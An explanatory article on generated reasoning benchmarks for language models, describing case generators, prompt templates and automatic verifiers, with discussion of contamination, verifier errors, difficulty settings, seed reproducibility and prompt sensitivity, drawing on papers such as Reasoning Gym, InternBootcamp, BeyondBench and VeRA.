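# Reproducible scoring of language-model reasoning with generated cases and automatic verifiers

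## The four parts of a generated reasoning benchmark

A reasoning benchmark is a set of problems with a method for marking the answers. Researchers use it to measure how well a language model handles questions that take several steps to work out. The familiar kind is a list of questions, each stored with a reference answer. An evaluation program sends each question to the model, extracts the final answer from the longer reply, and awards a point if it matches the reference answer. The score is the percentage of questions that earned a point. MATH-500, a widely used list of 500 mathematics problems, works this way.

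A generated reasoning benchmark uses four programs instead of the list of problems used in older benchmarks. The first generates problems using random numbers, the second turns each problem into a prompt, the third runs the model, and the fourth scores the response. The benchmark can supply new problems for every evaluation, and other people can rerun the scoring code. All four programs affect whether the score is reproducible and meaningful, but the scoring program matters most.

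### Why lists of questions fell short

A list that stays public for years can end up in models' training data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for this by giving Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and letting it continue. From this partial text, the model reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems and gave the right answer for 53.6% of all the problems. For Llama 3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, the rates were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released in May 2025, after the Qwen model, Qwen's rates dropped to 0% and 2%.

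When only a few words are missing, a model can often guess them, so this test can mistake guessing for recall. In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) tested seven models on problems from the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics contest more recent than any of the models. Given 80% of a problem's text, the models completed it word for word 6.2% of the time. Given 60%, they never did, so the figure for Qwen is still evidence of memorisation. Low recall is weaker evidence that a model has not seen the problems, because models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned from the Qwen2.5-Math series showed almost no such recall.

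Memorizing whole questions is the extreme case of a model answering from familiarity instead of reasoning. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) illustrates this with a model that may have to reason through a fourth school-mathematics question after seeing three, but can complete the next one from a learned pattern after seeing ten thousand. Newly generated problems prevent a model from recalling particular questions, but they do little to stop it from relying on a learned pattern, since all the problems from one program follow the same pattern.

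Fixed lists of questions can also become saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated once its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and are close to the highest level that seems attainable. The paper's index divides the gap between the scores of the best and fifth-best models by the statistical uncertainty of that gap, then converts the ratio into a number between 0 and 1. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 reached 0.7 or more, which counts as high or very high saturation. Age and size were the most consistent predictors, with older benchmarks tending to be more saturated and benchmarks with more questions less so. Neither keeping the questions secret nor building them from templates made a measurable difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks kept their questions secret. The template result suggests that using a generator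 is not enough to prevent saturation. A program that keeps producing problems of the same difficulty will presumably saturate much as a fixed list does, but its users can raise the difficulty, or draw more problems to reduce the uncertainty, without writing questions by hand.

A grader can mark correct answers wrong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review answers that six physics benchmarks had marked wrong and decide whether the fault lay with the model, the grader, or the question and its reference answer. They reviewed 152 apparent failures of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on three benchmarks with problems from public sources, and found that only four were the model's own errors. In one of the other cases, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and the reference answer was (√6/18)P. The two are equal, but the grader for the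 benchmark PHYBench awarded zero. The team then removed 13 of the 100 PHYBench questions as flawed and replaced the grader, and GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy rose from 26.5% to 90.2%. Because the team made both changes at once, these figures do not show how much each contributed, but the physicists attributed most of the PHYBench failures they reviewed to the grader.

Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) had already summarized such complaints in *Reasoning Gym*, describing existing benchmarks as "either fixed in size, quickly memorized, or too noisy". They responded with a library of more than 100 generators, each with a matching verifier. A generator is a program that produces problems from a few settings and a random seed. The seed is a number that fixes the program's random choices, so the same settings and seed produce the same problems again. A verifier is a program, or sometimes another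 language model, that decides whether a response is correct.

### What passes between the programs

*InternBootcamp* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger library with the same design. It has more than 1,000 kinds of task, most of which were written by a language model and then filtered by automatic checks. It is a good example because every task has the same interface. Two functions, `case_generator` and `prompt_function`, run before the model responds, and a third, `verify_function`, runs afterward.

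Each stage of the process works with a case, which is one concrete problem stored with everything needed to state it and to check an answer. Li and colleagues call this record an "identity". All the cases that one generator can produce make up a task family. One family in InternBootcamp is Game24, named after the card game in which players combine four numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach 24. In InternBootcamp's version, the target varies as well as the numbers.

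| Part | Receives | Returns | In the Game24 example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator (`case_generator`) | settings and a random seed | a case | numbers 8, 43, 65, 77 and target 28 |
| Prompt function (`prompt_function`) | the case | a prompt | a request to reach 28 with those numbers |
| Model run | the prompt and the run settings | a response | some reasoning, then `77 / (65 - 43) * 8` |
| Verifier (`verify_function`) | the response and the case | a verdict or score | correct |

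The example begins with the settings: four numbers, an upper limit of 100 for the numbers and the target, and the random seed 42. From these the generator makes a case with only two fields, the string "8 43 65 77" and the target 28. The prompt function inserts both into a prompt template, a fixed text with gaps for the details, to produce an instruction to use "8 43 65 77 to obtain 28 through basic arithmetics". The template also has to state the answer format so that a program can find the answer.

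Next, the model generates a response. It begins with reasoning, set off by markers, and ends with the expression `77 / (65 - 43) * 8` in a LaTeX box, a command that draws a frame around a formula. The verifier discards the reasoning, extracts the expression and checks it against the case. 65 minus 43 is 22, 77 divided by 22 is 3.5, and 3.5 times 8 is 28. The expression also uses each of the four numbers exactly once, so the answer is right. This decision, right or wrong, is the verdict. InternBootcamp expresses it as a score from 0 for completely incorrect to 1 for fully correct, which allows partial credit.

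The Game24 case contains no solution. The response in the example is correct, but so are `8 * 77 / (65 - 43)` and `8 / ((65 - 43) / 77)`. A verifier that only compared responses with the first of these two strings would reject the other, along with the response in the example. A verifier that uses the numbers and the target can test any expression. Li and colleagues chose the word "identity" because many problems have more than one solution and the record has to specify the problem completely.

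*ReSyn* (2026) puts the same idea into symbols. It replaces the usual dataset of question-answer pairs (Q, A) with question-verifier pairs (Q, V). One verifier can then serve every case in a task family. In families where each case has a single right answer, the case can store that answer as an extra field. A benchmark can use both arrangements, as does *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026), a test of reasoning in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. Some of its tasks ask which claims hold, and the verifier compares the response with a result computed by a logic program. Others ask the model to change a set of arguments so that a given claim fails, and the verifier makes the change and checks whether the claim fails.

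### The same design in symbols

Researchers who train models usually speak of "environments" where evaluators speak of benchmarks, and the difference in vocabulary can hide how close the two are. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026), in *RLVE*, who built a suite of 400 such environments, define one as a tuple

E = (I, P, R)

in which I is an input template, P a problem generator and R a verifier. A whole number d sets the difficulty. At difficulty d the generator draws a set of parameters p, for instance the length and the elements of an array that the model must sort. Filling the template with p gives the input I_p. Fixing the verifier to the same p gives R_p, a function that takes an output o from the model and returns a number, R_p(o).

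Here p is the case, I_p the prompt, o the response and R_p(o) the score. For Game24, p consists of 8, 43, 65, 77 and 28, o is the response that ends in `77 / (65 - 43) * 8`, and R_p(o) is 1. The model does not appear in E because it is what is being tested. The subscript p on both I and R means that the prompt and the check on the response must come from the same parameters. Zeng and colleagues also check by rule where they can. Their Sudoku verifier tests whether the grid in the response obeys the constraints, because a puzzle may have many solutions and a stored grid would cover only one.

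### Wrong verdicts and unsafe code

A verifier can make two kinds of error. A false rejection, which most papers call a false negative, is a correct response that the verifier marks wrong. A false acceptance, or false positive, is a wrong response that it marks correct. In Game24, a verifier that can only parse an asterisk as multiplication will reject correct answers that use "×". A verifier that computes the value of the expression without checking which numbers occur in it will accept `20 + 8`, or just `28`.

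False rejections lower a model's score and false acceptances raise it. The two can partly cancel, so a plausible average does not show that the verifier marks accurately. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, therefore define the two rates separately. The false-rejection rate is the share of correct responses that the verifier rejects, and the false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong responses that it accepts. They also point out that the designer decides what counts as "correct". A lucky guess deserves the point if the aim is a right final answer. If the aim is valid reasoning, giving the point to a right answer with faulty steps is a false acceptance, and a verifier that reads only the final expression cannot avoid it.

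When a task asks for a program, the verifier has to execute code that a language model wrote. Even in Game24, a carelessly written verifier might pass the model's expression straight to a Python interpreter, which would run whatever the model had put there. Sandboxes are used to contain this risk. A sandbox is an isolated environment with fixed software, limited resources and restricted access, in which code from a model or a benchmark runs. *Sandboxing*, a documentation page for Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), includes scorers that execute arbitrary code among the uses for a sandbox. The model does not have to be inside the sandbox. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that Inspect's evaluation software stays outside and sends commands into the sandbox when the model requests them.

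### What the separation allows

Keeping the parts separate lets an evaluator change one of them while holding the others fixed. If a model's score on the same cases changes under a different prompt template, the wording is the likely cause, apart from chance variation between runs. *Reasoning Core* (Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler, 2026), a collection of 50 generators, stores each problem's data separately from its prompt so that the formatting can be changed freely. ArgGYM varies the cases instead. Every model receives the same frozen set of 1,440 cases, which makes comparisons between models fair. The same generators and verifiers can also produce fresh cases, which guard against memorization because they have never been published.

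Rescoring, the least demanding of these experiments, means running a verifier again on saved responses without running the model again. In InternBootcamp's example, the verifier takes only the response and the case, apart from a setting for format credit, so two saved files and the code are enough for rescoring, even years later. AISI's *Scoring Workflow* gives a short program that marks one saved set of responses with four different grader models in turn. Deveci and colleagues used rescoring to test their ArgGYM verifier, which relies on a particular piece of logic software. They marked the saved responses again using a second, independently written program, and no overall score changed by more than 0.1 percentage points. This is good evidence that the scores do not depend on a quirk of the first program, though it does not test any assumption that the two programs share.

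Because different functions handle the parts, the parts can become inconsistent with one another. Sileo and colleagues audited other collections and confirmed material defects in 13 of the 105 Reasoning Gym tasks and in nine generators of another library, SynLogic. One Reasoning Gym scorer gave full marks to any answer that was not empty. One SynLogic generator could print constraints in the prompt that contradicted its stored solution, which breaks the link that the p in I_p and R_p stands for. The counts are a poor basis for ranking the libraries, because the audit was neither independent nor blind and the team had already spent a long time correcting its own collection. They do show that program-generated problems can be incorrect.

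Much of the evidence about such defects comes from people using verifiers for reinforcement learning rather than for benchmarks. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many responses, a verifier can assign each one a numerical reward, and training makes responses with high rewards more likely. Li and colleagues describe this use of InternBootcamp as a light modification in which the user plugs its scoring function into the training software. Gupta and Joshi drew on 58 studies of what goes wrong with such rewards. Training makes a verifier's mistakes conspicuous because a model rewarded for a wrong answer may learn to produce more answers of that kind. The model does not change during an evaluation, so an error rate from a training run may not hold for a benchmark with the same verifier. Rewards also often include more than correctness. InternBootcamp can subtract points for format and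 length, and Reasoning Gym's training runs added up to 0.2 for a well-formatted answer to the 1.0 for a correct one, although its evaluation tables report only the correctness part.

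## Generating cases with known answers

A generator has to produce a problem that makes sense and leave the verifier with enough information to mark any response. Careless random sampling can violate both requirements. If a Game24 generator picked the four numbers and the target independently, it might produce an impossible problem, such as making 100 from four 1s.

### From settings to a stored case

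Reasoning Gym's shortest-path family follows the usual sequence. The user first sets the parameters. By default, the grid has five to eight rows and five to eight columns, and each cell has a 40% chance of being an obstacle. The generator then uses the random seed to choose the grid's size, place the obstacles, and pick a start and a destination. It stores the grid and the settings with a shortest route, such as "up right right" in one example from Stojanovski and colleagues.

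A generator should reject invalid or trivial draws before storing them. A grid whose start lies next to its destination is trivial. A grid with no open route is invalid if the prompt only asks for a route, but Reasoning Gym's prompt tells the model to write "infeasible" when there is none, so the generator can keep such grids. Their share matters because a model that always wrote "infeasible" would get every one of them right. To limit how much a model can score by repeating one answer, Sileo and colleagues cap how often any answer can occur in a batch.

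*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 44 generated tasks, also rejects cases whose solutions are too long for the model. Its program estimates how many tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, a case will need. If the estimate exceeds 85% of the model's limit, the program cuts the problem size by a fifth and tries again. In Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves at about 12 tokens each. Eight disks need about 3,060 tokens and ten need about 12,276, before any reasoning. The rule keeps a model from failing because it runs out of tokens, but it can give easier cases to a model with a smaller limit. Two models' scores are then comparable only if both were given the same problem sizes.

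### Where the answer comes from

The easiest way to know a problem's answer is to start with the answer and build the problem from it. In one Reasoning Gym family, the generator chooses a word and prints it in large letters made of symbols, and the model has to read it. A Game24 generator could draw four numbers, combine them at random into 77 / (65 − 43) × 8, and use the result, 28, as the target. This guarantees at least one solution, but there may be others. Extra solutions do no harm in Game24, but they cause false rejections in families with a single stored answer.

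Puzzles that ask for a hidden rule are especially prone to having more than one defensible answer. In *A²RBench* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a rule as a program f and writes a second program g that should undo it. One such rule moves the item at position i in a 14-item list to position 3i mod 14. Running f on chosen inputs produces the examples and the reference answer, and the pipeline keeps the rule only if g(f(x)) = x for each input. Ma and colleagues prove that a rule which passes this test for all inputs has a unique solution, meaning that each input has one correct output. This proof assumes the rule is known, but the model being tested sees only the examples. If 1 becomes 2 and 2 becomes 4, then 3 could become 6 by doubling or 8 by taking powers of two. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that several rules can fit the same examples and favour the simplest, but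 no program can compute their measure of simplicity.

A solver lets the generator draw cases more freely. BeyondBench calculates the answers to arithmetic problems directly, and for puzzles such as Sudoku it runs constraint solvers that list every solution. It skips puzzles with no solution and accepts any listed solution when there are several. Sileo and colleagues use theorem provers for logic, planning software for planning problems and an algebra system for equations. These programs can take a long time on some cases, so the library sets time limits that grow with difficulty and stops any solver that stalls. As a result, the cases that are hardest for the solver may be missing from the benchmark. The solver works on a formal version of the problem, and Sileo and colleagues warn that the wording of a question may occasionally differ from it.

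The remaining option is to store only the rules that a solution must satisfy, as InternBootcamp does with Game24's numbers and target. This suits problems with too many solutions to list. However, a set of rules can have no solution, as happened with some River Crossing puzzles given to reasoning models in 2025. The generator therefore still needs to solve each case, or build it backwards from a solution, to ensure that a solution exists, even if it doesn't store the solution.

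### Setting the difficulty

Stojanovski and colleagues divide a generator's parameters into three kinds. Difficulty parameters control size and complexity, such as the number of nodes in a graph or the length of a word. Structural parameters change the form of the problem, such as the number of dimensions or the depth of a proof. Stylistic parameters change only the presentation. In puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, the number of people is a difficulty parameter, while the choice between calling them "knights" and "knaves" or "sages" and "fools" is a stylistic one. The division assumes that style has no effect on difficulty, but a change in wording may affect a particular model's performance even if the logic is no harder.

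For their evaluation, Stojanovski and colleagues gave most families an easy and a hard setting. The gap between the two varies a good deal:

| Family | Easy setting | Hard setting |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a square matrix in spiral order | 2 to 10 rows | 25 to 50 rows |
| Sorting numbers | 3 to 10 numbers | 50 to 100 numbers |
| Colouring a graph | 10 vertices, 3 colours | 10 to 20 vertices, 4 colours |
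| Splitting a string into palindromes | 5 to 15 letters | 5 to 15 letters |

The palindrome family has the same values in the easy and hard columns, and an extra colour can make a graph easier to colour. "Hard" is therefore a label for a list of settings, and the size of a drop in score depends partly on how far apart the chosen easy and hard settings are.

In 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini lost 71.9 percentage points on code, 33.8 on graphs, 33.1 on geometry and 25.6 on algorithms. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, lost 61.8 points on code, 29.6 on graphs, 11.8 on geometry and 27.9 on algorithms. The code category contains only two families, so its results are limited evidence about programming. Stojanovski and colleagues suggest that the models may have been applying solution templates instead of robust strategies.

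Part of the decline could have a simpler explanation, which is that longer answers leave more room for copying errors. Suppose a model uses the right method to read a matrix in spiral order and copies each number correctly 99.9% of the time. It will get a whole 10 × 10 matrix right with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. For a 50 × 50 matrix the probability is 0.999²⁵⁰⁰, or about 8%. Only the length of the answer differs between the two cases, so a steep fall in the score does not by itself show that the model is working differently.

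Sileo and colleagues use one number to control difficulty for all task families, instead of separate settings for each. When a quantity has to be whole, the program rounds up or down at random, so a proof depth of 2.3 would become 3 in 30% of cases and 2 in the rest. They tested GPT-5 at levels 0 and 5, with 200 cases per task at each level, and its failure rate was higher at level 5 on most tasks but not all. Such a test is worth running before treating a parameter as a measure of difficulty.

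### BeyondBench's three guarantees

Srivastava and colleagues argue that BeyondBench resists contamination, the leak of test problems into training data, because of three guarantees. Each problem family has far more possible cases than any fixed dataset, every case has a solution that a program can verify, and any case can be rewritten as an equivalent one that looks new.

BeyondBench counts combinations of parameters and random seeds to arrive at more than 10¹⁵ possible cases per task, but many combinations can produce the same case. N-Queens asks for n queens on an n × n chessboard with none attacking another, and BeyondBench uses boards from 4 to 12 squares wide. Unless the generator places some queens in advance, there are only nine different cases, however many random seeds it tries. An evaluation of 1,000 draws would repeat those nine problems, and the score would look far more precise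 than it was. For Tower of Hanoi, the paper derives more than 10¹⁸ cases from 3 to 12 disks, letters as peg names and random starting positions. With three pegs there are about 800,000 legal starting positions, and using three different letters as names brings the total to about 12 billion cases, most of which differ only in the letters. The rest of the 10¹⁸ would have to come from other details.

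If a family does have 10¹⁵ cases and the generator draws them evenly, the protection against chance matches is good. Srivastava and colleagues assume that a training corpus has fewer than 10¹² items, so a fresh case would match one of them with a probability below one in a thousand. For an evaluation of n cases from M possible ones, and a corpus of N items drawn from the same M, they give the probability of at least one match as

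1 − (1 − n/M)ᴺ ≈ 1 − e^(−nN/M)

BeyondBench tests open models on 1,000 cases per task variation. With n = 10³, M = 10¹⁵ and N = 10¹², the exponent is −1 and the probability of at least one match is 63%. This estimate is much too pessimistic because it treats the whole corpus as cases from one family, and one match in 1,000 would barely affect the score. The assumption of even drawing is more questionable, since popular and frequently copied items are more likely to enter a corpus than the uniform formula implies, as noted in the paper's appendix. If someone publishes the evaluation cases, they can enter a corpus however large the family is.

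Access to web search raised GPT-5's score by 16 to 17 points on MATH-500 and two years of AIME problems, but by only about 1.5 points on BeyondBench's hard tasks. This supports the claim that the individual answers were not available online. The model may still have learned a standard method for the problem family, which Srivastava and colleagues regard as legitimate learning.

The paper's guarantee of verifiable solutions with "zero false positives or negatives" holds only if the solver is correct, the list of solutions is complete, and the program extracts the model's answer without mistakes. Listing every solution also becomes impractical as problems grow. A computer can quickly list the 14,200 solutions to N-Queens on a 12 × 12 board, but the 64 × 64 boards that Srivastava and colleagues propose for future models have far too many to list. For those boards, the verifier would have to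 check the queens' positions against the rules instead.

An equivalent rewriting must preserve the answer or change it in a known way. Swapping all the 1s and 2s in a Sudoku swaps them in the solution too, whereas moving cells arbitrarily breaks up the rows and columns. Rewriting also produces more cases without adding new reasoning. There are 288 completed 4 × 4 Sudoku grids, but only 12 if relabeling the digits doesn't count as making a new grid. A model that has memorized one grid can no longer copy it after the digits are swapped, but the puzzle still requires the same deductions.

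An accurate count of cases does not measure their variety. Sileo and colleagues criticize Reasoning Gym for including individual planning puzzles, such as Tower of Hanoi. Their own library instead draws the available actions and their effects at random. Random generation can also limit variety. When a program builds sentences or formulas from a grammar and must reach a minimum depth, it tends to produce long chains with little branching. Their library has a "bushiness" setting that forces the structure to branch more.

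### Turning existing problems into generators

The generators so far start from a type of puzzle. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeRA*, start from source problems, the existing questions of a benchmark, and have a language model write a generator for each one. In the version of 23 November 2026, that model was GPT-5. For every source problem it writes a question template T, a generator G and an answer program V, which work together as follows:

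θ ← G(r), x = T(θ), (b, y) = V(θ)

The generator draws a set of values θ from a source of random numbers r. The template turns θ into a question x. The answer program checks whether the values are valid, records the result as b, and calculates the answer y. The system keeps the case only if b is true.

One source problem, from the 2024 AIME, gives the radius R = 13 of the circle through a triangle's corners, the radius r = 6 of the circle that touches its three sides from inside, and a condition about a right angle. The product of two of the sides is then 6Rr, or 468. With radii of 89 and 22, the same formula gives 11,748. The answer program cannot rely on the formula alone, because the formula also returns values for impossible triangles. For R = 10 and r = 6 it gives 360, although no triangle has an R smaller than 2r.

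Automatic checks run before any human review. The code must run on sampled values, and the generator must produce valid, nontrivial cases. The answer program must reproduce the source problem's known answer when given the original numbers. A language model also checks each finished question for errors, contradictions and ambiguity. If a check fails, GPT-5 receives the details and tries again, up to 20 times. All 1,319 problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, passed on the first attempt. So did 56 of the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, and the other four passed on later attempts. The system produced working programs for 89 of the 100 problems in Beyond-AIME, a harder and less widely used set. For the other 11, it reused the source problem and marked it as a repeat.

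Writing the programs cost about $100 for all of GSM8K, or less than eight cents a problem, and about $11 for each AIME problem. These amounts do not include the human audit. Generating a new case then takes one run of a local program.

In the audit, six PhD-level experts solved the questions without seeing the code and compared their answers with the program's. They accepted all 220 AIME and Beyond-AIME items, of which 209 were new and 11 were repeats. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it were p, the chance of finding no errors in the 209 new items would be (1 − p)²⁰⁹, which falls to 5% when p is 1.4%. Cheng and colleagues report this 1.4% as the upper bound at 95% confidence. Because cases from one generator may share a mistake, they also give a bound of 2.0% that counts each of the 149 generators once. Both bounds apply to new cases drawn from these generators, but not to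 the GSM8K variants, which no expert audited.

VeRA can also change the problem to make it harder. It might add a step, tighten a condition, or replace the right angle in the triangle problem with an arbitrary one. The modified problem has no known answer, so the strongest automatic check is unavailable. Instead, GPT-5 judges five proposed answers, two from the program and three with deliberate errors, and must classify at least four correctly. A judge that always gave the same verdict would fail, but one that guessed at random would pass about 19% of the time. On 50 test items, this rule accepted one bad problem and rejected three good ones. Requiring all five classifications to be correct accepted no bad problems but rejected 14 good ones.

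The experts initially accepted 1,733 of the 2,299 harder candidates, or 75.4%. In the rest, they found answer programs that failed at boundary values, questions with two possible readings, and values that made the problem too easy. Repairs brought the number of usable problems to 2,187, or 95.1%. The contrast with the 220 acceptances suggests that matching a known answer is a valuable safeguard, although the harder variants also gave the programs more chances to fail. A single model can be a weak judge of difficult answers. In a separate experiment on 58 competition problems, GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting accepted an average of 24.7 of 137 wrong answers and rejected 27.7 of 58 correct ones. When five copies of the model debated each answer, the averages fell to 3 and 21, but this took up to 25 calls per answer.

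Variants intended to be harder did not always lower models' scores. Cheng and colleagues tested 16 models from 2025 on 14 problems from one of the 2024 AIME papers, and the average score fell from 84.9% on the originals to 68.7% on the harder variants. It fell to 58.6% when they used the candidate variant that GPT-5 ranked hardest for each problem. Without that selection, the harder variants made almost no difference on Beyond-AIME, and on AMO-Bench, a set of olympiad problems, the average rose from 31.8% to 44.6%. The method can only keep problems whose answers a program can calculate and a judge can recognize, which probably excludes many of the hardest ones. It is best suited to benchmarks on which models already score highly.

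### Familiarity and the fall on AIME 2024

Fresh cases that keep the original calculation offer a way to test whether models do better on problems they have met before. Cheng and colleagues had the 16 models answer each source problem and each fresh case five times. The average scores were:

| Source problems | Original | Fresh cases | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.85% | 95.20% | +0.35 |
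| Beyond-AIME | 58.34% | 57.30% | −1.04 |
| AIME 2025 | 79.21% | 72.13% | −7.08 |
| AIME 2024 | 84.46% | 70.25% | −14.21 |

All 16 models scored lower on the fresh versions of both AIME sets. Cheng and colleagues attribute the drop to the models' familiarity with the original problems. Scores changed little on GSM8K, which is widely known but easy, and on Beyond-AIME, which is hard but less well known. The AIME problems are both hard and widely known, and scores fell twice as much on the older set as on the newer one. The same pattern appeared when Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the programs instead of GPT-5.

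The controls make it unlikely that rewriting lowers scores in general. They are weaker evidence that the new AIME cases are no harder than the originals. GSM8K is so easy that a modest increase in difficulty might not affect scores. Beyond-AIME is a better comparison, but it consists of different problems, and changing the numbers may complicate some problems more than others. One failure that Cheng and colleagues describe is on a problem about colouring the corners of a regular polygon. The original has eight corners and the variant has twelve, so the solution has to consider more possibilities. Gemini 3 Pro handled the possibilities that also occur in the original, then made a mistake on a new one. That could be because it relied on a familiar solution, or just because the problem was longer. DeepSeek V3.2 gave clearer evidence of such reliance when it solved a problem about a 5 × 5 grid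 but treated the 1 × 2 grid in the variant as a 2 × 2 square.

The 16 declines are also not independent confirmations, because every model faced the same 60 variants of 30 problems. If the variants of four problems had become too hard for all the models, that alone could have lowered the average by up to 13 points. The confidence interval of 11.4 to 17.0 points reflects differences between models and does not account for the choice of problems. Cheng and colleagues checked that the 2024 and 2025 variants differed from their originals by similar amounts, but they note that this measures the size of the edits, not difficulty.

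The results for individual models provide some evidence that difficulty does not explain the whole fall. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax M2 scored almost the same on the original AIME 2024 problems, 84.0% and 84.7%, but on the same fresh cases Claude fell by 10 points and MiniMax by 29. Different exposure to the originals could explain this gap, as could a difference in how well the models adapt to new numbers. It is less clear why harder cases alone would separate two models that started level. Familiarity plausibly caused a substantial part of the fall, but the data do not show that it caused all 14 points. As a better test, Cheng and colleagues propose repeating the comparison with problems published after all the models' training data ended. If familiarity is the cause, scores should not fall in that comparison.

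### Getting the same cases again

To repeat an evaluation, other researchers need the same cases, and a random seed is not always enough to reproduce them. The generator uses its random numbers in sequence, so adding a single draw near the start of the program can shift every later value. A new version of a software library may also choose items from a list differently, so that the same seed produces different problems even if the generator's code is unchanged. Neither change causes an error message, so two teams could both report results for "seed 42" without noticing that they used different cases.

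Time limits can have a similar effect. A solver might finish within the limit on a fast computer but not on a slow one. The slow computer would then reject the case and draw another, and the two sets could differ from that point on.

VeRA avoids one of these problems by giving each draw its own seed, the value that determines its random numbers. It computes the seed from the names of the source problem and the generator and the number of the draw, using a hash function, which always turns the same text into the same value. The seventh case is then the same whether or not the program has generated the first six. A change to the generator or a library could still alter it, so researchers also need to record the versions of both. Saving the cases themselves is safer still, because the saved file does not depend on the generating software.

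Making cases repeatable can conflict with keeping them out of training data. BeyondBench uses the random seed 42 in all its experiments and its code is public, so anyone with the right software versions can generate the evaluation cases and train a model on them. An evaluator can instead generate cases from a new random seed, keep it private until all the models have responded, and then publish the seed and the exact cases. This protects those particular cases, but a developer could still have trained a model on thousands of others from the same generator.

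## Turning a case into a prompt

The same case can become many prompts. A Game24 case holds only four numbers and a target, so the template supplies the rest of the prompt, including the rules, the layout of the data and the instructions for writing the answer.

### What the template fixes

The template has to state every rule that the verifier enforces. If a Game24 prompt only asked the model to make 28 from 8, 43, 65 and 77, `8 + 8 + 77 - 65` would be a reasonable answer. But a verifier that requires each number exactly once would reject it for using 8 twice and leaving out 43, and the model would lose a point for breaking a rule it was never given.

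The template also fixes the encoding, the way a case's data appear as text. A program can print a grid as rows of symbols or list the coordinates of its obstacles. With rows of symbols, the model has to work out which character is directly below another, whereas with coordinates it can identify (2, 3) and (3, 3) as neighbours because only one number differs, by 1. A graph can appear as a list of edges, such as "A–B, B–C", or as a table with a row and a column for every node. For 50 nodes and 100 edges, the list has 100 entries and the table has 2,500. The encoding changes the amount of bookkeeping but not the puzzle, so scores from two encodings of one task family are not directly comparable.

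Some templates include solved problems, which researchers call in-context examples. Li and colleagues wrote InternBootcamp templates that state the same case in different languages. A system message, a block of general instructions placed before the user's message, may add requirements. InternBootcamp's system message requires the model to put its reasoning between two tags and then write a detailed answer for the user.

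Finally, the software wraps the text in a chat format, which uses special markers to show the model where the user's message begins and ends. Each model family has its own format. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) gave small open models mathematics problems with a mathematics instruction inside the chat format, with the chat format alone, and with neither. The models did best with both. Scores fell without the chat format, particularly for models trained to follow instructions, although some models without that training may do better with the bare question.

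### Two answer instructions for one case

Suppose two prompts contain the instruction "Use each of the numbers 8, 43, 65 and 77 exactly once, with basic arithmetic, to obtain 28" and differ only in the sentence that follows it. The verifier looks for an expression in a LaTeX box.

| Answer instruction | End of a correct response | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Put the final expression in `\boxed{}`. | `\boxed{77 / (65 - 43) * 8}` | correct |
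| Write the final expression on the last line, after "Answer:". | `Answer: 77 / (65 - 43) * 8` | incorrect, because the verifier finds no box |

The second verdict is a false rejection, because the response did what the prompt asked. If every response failed this way, the score would be zero and someone would notice. A partial failure is harder to spot. A model that boxes its answers out of habit would still earn points under the second prompt, so the mismatch would favour it over a model that followed the instruction.

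The opposite mismatch occurs when a verifier built for bare expressions receives a boxed one. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four widely used verifier configurations on answers that were correct by construction. They accepted between 0% and 75.1% of the boxed answers. Xin does not count the rejections as defects, because some of these programs were never advertised as extracting answers from a box. A benchmark designer therefore has to choose the answer instruction and the verifier together.

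### How much the prompt can change a score

Some of the largest reported effects come from changing the character that separates in-context examples, which adds no information to the prompt. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 separators and changed nothing else. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects, the gap between the best and worst separators was 18.3 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. These are total gaps from worst to best, although the paper's abstract gives the variation as "±23%". On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the gaps for the same models were smaller, from 1.8 to 10.5 points.

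Su and colleagues also say that the choice of separator can put any model in the lead. In their full MMLU results, Qwen leads with some separators and Gemma with others, but Llama leads only if the models get different separators. A template without in-context examples avoids the problem.

*Brittlebench* covers a wider range of changes. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing their meaning and tested eight models. For each type of change, they measured the drop in score from the original prompt to the worst variant. Typos and other word-level damage lowered scores by 6.5 to 9.4 points. Padding the prompt with extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks lowered them by 0.8 to 21.6 points. Paraphrases lowered the scores of seven models by at most 1.2 points, but GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, lost 5.7. A program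 that fills in a template does not make random typos, so the results for padding and paraphrases are more relevant to a generated benchmark.

A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. That figure includes swaps between models with almost the same scores, and each model answered each version only once, so some of the ranking changes may be due to chance.

The kind of task also matters. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) moved the instruction away from the text it applied to. The accuracy of five small open models fell by between 6 and 47 points when they classified news items or film-review sentences. On two reasoning benchmarks, the same move changed accuracy by at most 6.3 points. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest that a longer question makes the task clear by itself, but did not test this explanation.

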